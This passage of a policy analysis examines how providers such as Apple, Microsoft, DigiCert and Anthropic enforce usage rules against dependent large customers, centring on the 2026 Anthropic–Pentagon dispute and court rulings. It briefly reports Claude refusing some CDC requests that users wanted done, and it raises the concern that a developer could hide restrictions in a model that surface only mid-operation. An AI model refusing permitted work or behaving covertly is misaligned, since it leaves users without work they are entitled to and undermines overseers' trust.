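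Apple's action against Facebook was close to an ideal partial suspension. Losing only the research app might have been too mild a penalty, but losing all its internal apps disrupted work across Facebook without harming iPhone users. The suspension also ended the misuse on iPhones, though Facebook kept a version of the research app running on Android until it stopped recruiting people for the program about three weeks later.

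The case shows that a provider will impose a brief, limited penalty on a very large customer. It is much weaker evidence that Apple would have removed Facebook's public apps if Facebook had refused to stop.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit had collected about 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls, according to Calcalist's summary of the investigation, *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations*. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on August 15 and said that its standard terms prohibited this type of use.

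Microsoft had promised not to read customers' files in such an investigation, so its reviewers used the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

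A developer that has agreed not to log a customer's prompts would face a similar problem. Its billing records could show which models the customer used, how heavily and when, which may raise suspicion but rarely proves misuse. Microsoft had already missed misuse once, when a review it commissioned had found no evidence by May 2025 that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025).

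Before publishing its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft dealt with the uncertainty partly by giving the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A developer could similarly ask the insurer for evidence that claims handlers reviewed the model's refusals. But Microsoft's final findings still left open what was in the files and how the military had used them, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out.

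On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and still supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and AI translation. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group of Microsoft workers, welcomed the decision but complained that it covered "a small subset of services to only one unit," according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025). Human Rights Watch and other groups wanted Microsoft to examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities.

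By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. Intelligence sources cited in *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) said it appeared to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press (AP) that the decision had done "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military (report carried by SecurityWeek). Microsoft declined to tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

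Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data and lost nothing, according to Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, but they had good reason to play down any loss. A different account emerged a year later in the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the October 7 attacks. Israel's domestic security service said in a statement that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the original recordings of his calls since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access, according to court filings described in The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk*. The defendant was challenging six copies that the FBI had received, and no ruling had been reported by mid-October 2026.

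If that statement is accurate, the move was less complete than officials claimed, and Microsoft's decision caused collateral harm it may not have foreseen. Neither account shows whether the surveillance continued elsewhere.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, presented the episode as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" against state surveillance. That is true of services on the company's own servers. But seven weeks passed between the newspaper report and Microsoft's announcement, enough time for a customer to move its data if it was able to. Some of that delay was necessary for Microsoft to investigate the allegations fairly.

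The dispute also seems to have hurt Microsoft's business. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported in May 2026 that the ministry wanted a smaller contract when the current one ended that year. Defense units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with simpler products such as desktop software. Some of that work might have moved anyway, because Amazon and Google already had a large government cloud contract called Nimbus.

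The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry. According to Globes, Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary told headquarters enough about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The staff who know most about a large customer are often responsible for keeping its business, which gives them a reason not to report what they learn.

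### The certificates that DigiCert could not revoke in a day

Web certificates are the clearest example of dependence hindering enforcement. When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a small file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. An authority can revoke a certificate, and browsers may then refuse to connect to the site until its owner installs a new one.

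In July 2024, DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, discovered a mistake in how it had checked who controlled some web addresses. It had asked customers to add a random code to their address records but, in some cases, had not ensured that the code began with an underscore, which prevents it from matching a real web address. DigiCert (2024) explained that the chance of a match was practically negligible. The mistake affected about 0.4 percent of the relevant checks, but industry rules still required DigiCert to revoke every affected certificate within 24 hours.

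DigiCert's case resembles an AI developer's problem, although its customers had not misused anything, because DigiCert had to enforce a rule against customers who would suffer if it did. It also had an unusually strong reason to be strict. A month earlier, Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting another certificate authority, Entrust, after a series of failures that included revoking certificates late. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that a similar decision against DigiCert would have destroyed or badly damaged its business.

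DigiCert therefore first told customers that it could allow no extensions. The revocations covered 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. One customer, Alegeus, ran a payment platform for health-benefit accounts. It had hundreds of clients who needed to help replace their certificates, and its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. Alegeus asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the court can hear the case properly. The court granted the order about 20 hours after DigiCert's notice, before the deadline.

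Alegeus argued that revocation would cut millions of people off from their healthcare accounts, while a seven-day delay would do DigiCert no harm. It also pointed out that DigiCert had caused the problem. CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the industry body that writes the certificate rules, sets out these arguments and notes that the court did not receive all the contract documents. The main services agreement that Alegeus relied on had no relevant clause on revocation, but DigiCert's published subscriber terms allowed it to revoke certificates without notice.

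Several differences could explain why Alegeus succeeded where Parler failed. Parler had admitted a breach, and the judge had seen the clauses that allowed AWS to act. Hosting Parler might also have endangered other people, whereas the people most at risk in the Alegeus case were those who would lose service. Timing probably mattered too. Parler sued after going offline, and AWS had time to respond before the judge ruled. Alegeus used its 24 hours' notice to get an order before the cut-off began.

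If the developer gave notice that it would suspend all forty of the insurer's processes, the insurer could make an argument like Alegeus's on behalf of policyholders waiting for payment. That argument would be weaker if the developer suspended only the process that wrongly refused claims, because continuing that process would also harm policyholders.

DigiCert soon extended the exception to other customers. Less than an hour after receiving the order, it decided to give customers up to 120 hours, according to its public incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024). The order was one reason, but DigiCert had also spent much of the previous night talking to browser companies and to customers whose critical services were at risk. In an update, it invited customers to request a delay if they had "exceptional circumstances."

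So many customers asked for exceptions that DigiCert couldn't sort the real emergencies from the rest, so it let everyone who had not finished replacing their certificates wait until August 3. DigiCert later said, in the discussion below Rowley's report, that allowing an exception for one customer had prompted many others to ask. The main reason customers gave was a lack of time. Some had mistaken the warning email for a scam, and most did not use software that could replace certificates automatically.

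The browser companies did not force DigiCert to act on time either. A Chrome representative told DigiCert that Google expected it to follow the rules and had no authority to grant exceptions, but that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. The delay alone would not lead Google to punish it. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that websites might be disrupted.

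DigiCert finished revoking the web certificates on August 3, just under five days after notifying customers. Two days earlier, Alegeus had reached an agreement with DigiCert and promised to replace its certificates. Customers' dependence therefore delayed the revocations by a few days but did not prevent them.

The delay of a few days may have been a reasonable compromise. A reader commenting on *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* asked what danger it created, since Alegeus had clearly authorized its own certificates, and why the certain disruption to healthcare should be ignored. Matt Palmer, a certificate specialist, took the opposite view in a discussion opened by Ladd (2024), *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*. He argued that authorities suspend dangerous drivers' licenses before those drivers cause an accident, and that anyone who wants to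 keep a faulty certificate should have to prove it safe.

Another participant, Mike Shaver, worried that if a restraining order costs less than replacing certificates, customers would have little reason to prepare for the next replacement. An AI developer would face the same problem if courts routinely protected customers who had no fallback. The certificate industry has responded partly by shortening certificates' lifetimes, which pushes customers to automate replacement.

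### The removal of Symantec and Entrust

Browser companies had dealt with a much larger version of this problem in 2017. Google concluded that Symantec, which had issued roughly 30 percent of the certificates on the web, had repeatedly failed to ensure that its certificates were properly checked. If Chrome had rejected them all at once, its users would have seen warnings on a large share of the sites they visited, and many might have blamed Chrome or learned to click through them.

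Google proposed a gradual removal in March 2017 and completed it in October 2018. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, postponed its final step from October to December because more than 1 percent of the million most popular websites still relied on the old certificates.

The delay protected those websites much more than it protected Symantec, which agreed in August 2017 to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950m and a minority stake. A slow withdrawal can still be a severe penalty if everyone believes it will happen. Google published the dates on which Chrome would stop accepting Symantec's certificates, so website owners knew when the warnings would start.

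Google used a gentler method for Entrust, which was much smaller. From November 2024, less than five months after the announcement, Chrome rejected new Entrust certificates but accepted older ones until they expired, so no website suddenly lost a working certificate. An AI developer could similarly stop a customer from adding new processes while letting existing ones continue, but this would not stop misuse in a process already running.

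### X and Grok in the app stores

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, to create sexualized images of real women and of children. On January 9, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until the problem was fixed. Neither company removed the apps, although both had rules against such material.

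X restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers that day. Within a week it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, and regulators elsewhere were investigating, so it is hard to know how much the risk of losing the app stores contributed to X's decisions.

Apple and Google had removed Parler within days in 2021. X had many times as many users, and its owner, Elon Musk, had considerable political influence. Either could explain why Apple and Google treated X differently, as could X's changes to Grok, which gave them a reason to wait.

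### Dependence, size and politics

A customer's own dependence seems to offer little protection against being cut off. Parler depended on AWS for everything, and AWS cut it off with about a day's notice. Amazon could afford to lose Parler, which was a small part of a cloud business that brought in about $45bn in 2020. DigiCert and the browser companies were slower to act because many other people relied on the certificates. The insurer is therefore likely to be protected more by the policyholders waiting for payments than by its own losses.

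Size is harder to separate from this effect, since large customers tend to have more people relying on them. Apple suspended Facebook's internal apps even though Facebook was among the largest companies in the world, but it kept the penalty short and avoided the part of Facebook that iPhone users cared about. Microsoft also acted against a large government customer while keeping most of the contract. Both companies could punish a powerful customer because they could act against a part of the service that few others needed.

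Politics and publicity seem to have affected whether providers acted and when. Amazon had been complaining to Parler for weeks but suspended it only after the attack on the Capitol. Apple acted the day after TechCrunch's report. Microsoft acted after the Guardian's investigation and months of protests by its employees. Rob Enderle, an industry analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, thought Microsoft was trying to do the minimum needed to avoid sanctions and boycotts. Political pressure can also protect a customer, as it did when President Trump intervened for ZTE.

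A customer that expects a provider to tolerate misuse may therefore be right only until the misuse becomes public. In the earlier model, the deeply integrated insurer put the chance of withdrawal after detection at 2 percent. That chance might rise sharply if a newspaper discovered that the insurer was refusing claims without review, because continuing to serve it would then damage the developer's reputation too. The insurer would have to consider leaks by its employees as well as the developer's monitoring.

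These conclusions rest on a handful of public cases, which leave out customers who gave in to a warning, just as studies of imposed sanctions leave out targets that gave in to a threat. If Parler had satisfied AWS in December 2020, few people outside the two companies would have heard about the complaints. The public cases also leave out misuse that a provider discovered and decided to ignore.

Suppose a provider found serious misuse by 100 large customers. Sixty stopped after a private warning, 35 carried on without penalty, and the provider suspended the other five. Outsiders might learn only about the five suspensions. In that case, the public record would be the same if 35 customers had stopped after a warning and the provider had let 60 carry on.

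## The dispute over Claude at the Pentagon

Disputes between a provider and a large customer usually stay private, but the one between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) reached two federal courts in 2026. The court record includes emails and internal memos. Anthropic refused to lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. The government responded by excluding the company from defense work, then took about seven months to stop using the model.

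### How the military came to rely on Claude

Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts Judge Rita Lin set out in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic gained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Until recently, Claude was the only leading model available in the department's classified cloud.

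Other contractors built Claude into products for the military. Palantir, a data-analysis company, used Claude in its Maven Smart System to sort and analyze intelligence. To replace Claude there, the department needed a new model it could approve for classified work, and it needed Palantir to change its product.

Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The department gave Anthropic its clearance and the $200m agreement while both prohibitions were in force.

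### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December until early March. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, which made it harder for Michael to make an exception for Anthropic.

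Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. He believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

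At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would prevent it from working with the department's partners or other agencies and designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of sensitive purchases. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law gives the president some control over what companies supply for national defense.

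Lin thought the threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply Claude were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. They make more sense as bargaining. The threat to exclude Anthropic was somewhat hard to believe while the military still relied on Claude, since the military would lose the model too, but the threat to compel supply did not have that weakness. The department never carried out the threat to compel supply, so no court decided whether the law allows the government to override a developer's usage policy.

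Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months.

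Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, before the two sides broke off talks, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party."

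The evidence before Lin contradicted much of this. Anthropic only handed over the model to the department or a contractor. Once they had deployed it, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also could not update a model remotely. It had to train a new one, which cloud companies and the department tested before the military used it.

Anthropic also could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring tool could not block anything. Lin found that the two prohibitions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

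Claude at the Pentagon was therefore a customer-controlled deployment, and Anthropic had almost no ability to withdraw the models it had already delivered. In the earlier model of deterrence, Anthropic's chance of detecting deliberate misuse was close to zero unless someone leaked it. If a newspaper had revealed that the department was using Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, Anthropic could have complained, ended its contracts or refused to supply the next version. But the installed copy would have kept working while the department looked for a replacement.

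A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model can ask, as Anthropic seems to have done once. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny. Michael wrote that the episode had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

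Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the exchange. Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to how it used Claude in the operation, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. But a customer that depends on a model may take a question about its use as a warning that the developer may withdraw it. This makes it hard for a developer without access to logs to investigate misuse informally. Such questions are less provocative if the contract already sets out who may ask them and when.

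### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had excluded it under two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A 2010 law on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
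| Did Anthropic pose a risk that the law covers? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was it lawful to exclude Anthropic before hearing its side? | No | Yes, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 but left the department free to switch suppliers by lawful means. In August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in their announcements, and Michael had treated Anthropic's growing hostility "through the press" as part of the risk in his memo.

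The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly build its moral judgments into a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the danger, Anthropic could not have removed it by accepting "all lawful uses." She also thought a department that feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating after the designation. By April the government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity.

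By then the government had largely abandoned its claim about remote access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it had lost trust in the company. Lin did not think public criticism could justify that loss of trust, or that an American company that openly insisted on contract terms was the kind of adversary Congress had in mind.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

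The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record of the litigation, recounts that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI suppliers during an active conflict. A developer that tried to stop serving the military during a war might face the same argument, because a judge unwilling to interfere with the department's choice of supplier may be equally reluctant to let a supplier interrupt an operation.

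In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas noted that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work government users had requested.

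In one such case in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin had given these refusals little weight because Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas thought such refusals helped show that a restriction in the model could interfere with the government's work even if nobody intended it to.

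Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch" for models in use. Katsas answered that the military would need new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," and that Anthropic would decide how each one behaved. He had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but thought the law depended on its actions rather than its motives.

This reasoning covers the only influence Anthropic still had, which was its control over future versions. A developer that cannot switch off an installed model can still influence a dependent customer this way, because the old model falls behind competitors' newer ones. Katsas treated that influence as a possible supply chain risk in itself, so a government customer may still worry about future versions even after a developer gives up remote control.

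The judges also disagreed with Lin about why the government had acted. They noted that Amodei had called for limits on military AI for years, and that the department had responded by expanding its work with Anthropic. The department acted only when the contract talks failed. Katsas wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual," as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

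Katsas's explanation of what started the dispute is persuasive, since the department had tolerated Anthropic's views until it wanted a different contract. Lin's is more persuasive about the scale of the response. Anthropic's refusal to change two terms might explain why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told a defense contractor it could not use Claude for unrelated civilian work. The courts were also judging partly different measures. Only Lin was reviewing that wider ban, while the D.C. Circuit considered Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

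Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage," so she concluded that the word covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach," and Rao had described the model as "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

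Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. Her concern is understandable because every AI developer shapes how its next model behaves. If that is enough to create a supply chain risk, OpenAI and Google create one too, and the Secretary can decide which of them to exclude. He must still find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the majority allowed him to choose a "clean break" without examining each possible use of Claude.

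Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's findings about retaliation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that it had received less procedural protection than suspected foreign terrorist organizations do. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors," according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

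In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, he noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, both decisions stand. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, so a developer can be an unacceptable risk under one law but not the other.

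### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government mainly objected that Anthropic's terms gave a private company a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, made this case in the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on an important technology creates an operational risk, even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

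The democratic part of this argument is strong. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or cut off its funding, but neither can easily remove the head of an AI company. If one company can forbid autonomous weapons because it considers them unsafe, another could forbid helping an ally whose government it dislikes. A military that accepted every supplier's conditions would be following many private foreign policies, some of which might conflict.

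Soldiers also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Suppose a base uses Claude to aim its defenses against incoming drones, and an attack comes too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The officers need to know before the attack whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare if some of the aircraft turn out to have pilots. If only the developer can tell them, it has a say in the operation even if it always allows the use. Michael said Anthropic's leaders proposed something close to this in December, when they told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions.

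A company could also hide its conditions inside the model. Testing the model on thousands of sample requests may miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. The military might then discover the restriction during the operation it was meant to prevent.

Anthropic denied having such a role. In his public refusal, Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions" and pointed out that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Its two prohibitions had applied from the beginning, and the department could have bought a different model. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. On this view, the company was deciding what it would sell, and the department could have protected the military's freedom to act without punishing the seller by declining to renew the contract.

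Developers may also know things about their models that commanders do not. Amodei described the limits as a judgment about what Claude can do and where it fails, much as an aircraft manufacturer might set a maximum load. The comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also objected to the surveillance that a perfectly reliable model would make possible. The second objection is a political judgment, and the government was entitled to disagree with it.

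The strongest reply to the government is that the executive branch usually decides first what counts as "lawful," and it may do so in secret. If it is wrong, a court may take years to correct it, assuming anyone affected finds out and can sue. Until then, a limit in a contract may be the only check. Supporters of the government can answer that Congress and the courts exist to provide that check, and that a company is a poor substitute when they fail.

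The veto objection is strongest against controls that a supplier can use during an operation or hide inside a model. Anthropic could not use the models it had delivered to intervene in an operation. Hidden restrictions are a real concern, but an "all lawful uses" clause does little to prevent them, as Lin's reasoning implies. The objection is weakest against a published limit that the customer accepted before building on the model.

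The military's dependence on Claude complicates the claim that it could easily have switched to another supplier. A customer that needs months to replace a model cannot freely refuse the developer's terms in the meantime, even if it accepted those terms in the past. The government could reasonably want to escape that position, but it could have done so by bringing in a second supplier, without making Anthropic change its contract or barring the company from defense work.

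### Seven months to replace one model

On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about September 1. Three months later, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On September 10, after the deadline had passed, an official announced that the department had moved 90 percent of its work off Claude and that Maven had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials aimed to finish moving classified work by October. But sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven in late September. Both accounts could be true if Maven's main functions had switched while some users or smaller tools still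 relied on Claude. The official and the BBC's sources could also have different ideas of when a system has finished moving.

On October 5, seven months after the removal order and about five weeks after the original deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report relaying the BBC's coverage, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

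Civilian agencies had moved much faster. On the day of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the agency that buys technology for the rest of the government suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. All were under the same order, so the difference in speed probably owes a lot to how deeply each had integrated the model. But a fast block doesn't show how well people worked afterwards. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude before it told staff to identify dependencies and alternatives.

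The Pentagon's seven months are therefore the best available figure for how long a deeply integrated customer may need to replace a model, but the move was orderly. Claude kept working throughout, so officials could test replacements and had little reason to rush before the deadline. In an emergency, they might have restored the most important functions within weeks, with worse results. Classified systems also need approvals that an insurer's systems would not. On the other hand, the department had a presidential order and several large developers competing to replace Claude, which few customers would have.

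Anthropic's standard 30 days' notice of termination would have covered only about a seventh of this period. If the insurer needed seven months instead of the 30 days assumed earlier, a cut-off without a wind-down would cost it about $1.3bn, almost seven times as much. The higher cost would make it harder for a developer to threaten such a cut-off.

The Pentagon concluded that it should not depend on a single model again, and it brought several developers into its classified systems. One was OpenAI, which had agreed to its own terms with the department. Having several suppliers protects the military against outages, commercial disputes and unwelcome usage policies. It also makes each developer easier to replace, which reduces its influence over how the military uses its model. If all of them accept "any lawful use" clauses, the military can also turn to a second supplier for a use that the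 first has forbidden.

A developer that wants to keep its rules might still welcome a backup, because it makes a suspension less dangerous for the military, as it would for the insurer's policyholders. A backup also weakens the government's case for forcing the developer to supply it.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most an average of $100m a year to Anthropic. The company told Lin that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." It expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the department. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

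Retaliation could therefore have cost Anthropic many times the value of the account. This supports the earlier conclusion that a developer's largest losses may come from other customers. It also shows how governments differ from private customers, since the insurer could cancel its own contract but could not order thousands of other companies to leave Anthropic.

Anthropic had an interest in making its predicted losses look large because it was asking a court for protection. Its revenue grew severalfold in 2026. That growth does not show that the threat was empty, because Lin's injunction had blocked much of the threat since March, and revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

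The government also narrowed its position when it had to defend it in court. Hegseth had announced a ban on any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the Justice Department told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for civilian work. It said the designation she was reviewing even let them use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. The law firm Wiley lists these concessions in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Contractors who started dropping Claude in the first days after the announcement could not have known that the government would later allow these uses.

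### Why refusing new terms differs from enforcing old ones

The dispute is only indirect evidence about whether a developer would withdraw access over misuse. Nobody proved that the department had broken either prohibition, and Anthropic never cut off its service. The department tried to change the contract and left when Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's refusal is some evidence of its resolve, because it accepted losing a prominent customer, and risked losing far more, to keep two rules that it could not enforce technologically. Other customers who had assumed Anthropic would abandon any rule for a large enough account had reason to revise their view. But the dispute also showed how a powerful customer can retaliate, and other developers may have concluded that they should accept the government's terms from the start.

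But refusing new terms was easier than withdrawing access would have been. Anthropic did not have to investigate anyone or prove a breach, and its refusal did not interrupt anything soldiers were using. It offered to keep serving the department during the transition. If it had discovered misuse during a war and wanted to stop serving the military immediately, it would have had to weigh the harm from that misuse against the danger to troops who relied on Claude for other purposes.

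## Writing a right to suspend that survives dependence

After building Claude into classified systems, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions, and then needed seven months to replace the model. Before signing, other large customers have tried to remove a supplier's right to suspend them, while several suppliers were still competing for the contract. Even if the final contract includes that right, the supplier may still have to defend it in court.

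### How customers bargain the right away

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2bn contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud and AI services to Israel's government, including its military. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in October 2025, from leaked finance ministry documents, that the contract forbids both companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A company that restricted use anyway would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to +972, Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept such conditions.

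Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The Intercept (2024) had already found that Nimbus runs on an "adjusted" policy that Google and the Israeli government drafted together. Google responded to the 2025 report by saying that it had always been clear about which terms govern the contract and that nothing had changed. Amazon said that it can't see what customers do with its services. Amazon had previously taken Parler offline under its standard terms, with about a day's notice.

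Israeli officials feared that employees, shareholders or a foreign court might push the companies into withdrawing. That fear was reasonable, because Nimbus serves civilian ministries as well as the army, and a complete cut-off could have stopped services for people uninvolved in any misuse. But the reported ban also covers narrow steps, like the one Microsoft took against Unit 8200, that would have left those people's services running. The digital rights group EFF wrote to both companies in late 2024 about the risks of Nimbus and, more than a year and a half later, had seen no meaningful action from either. If the leaked documents are accurate, any serious restriction would have put the companies in breach.

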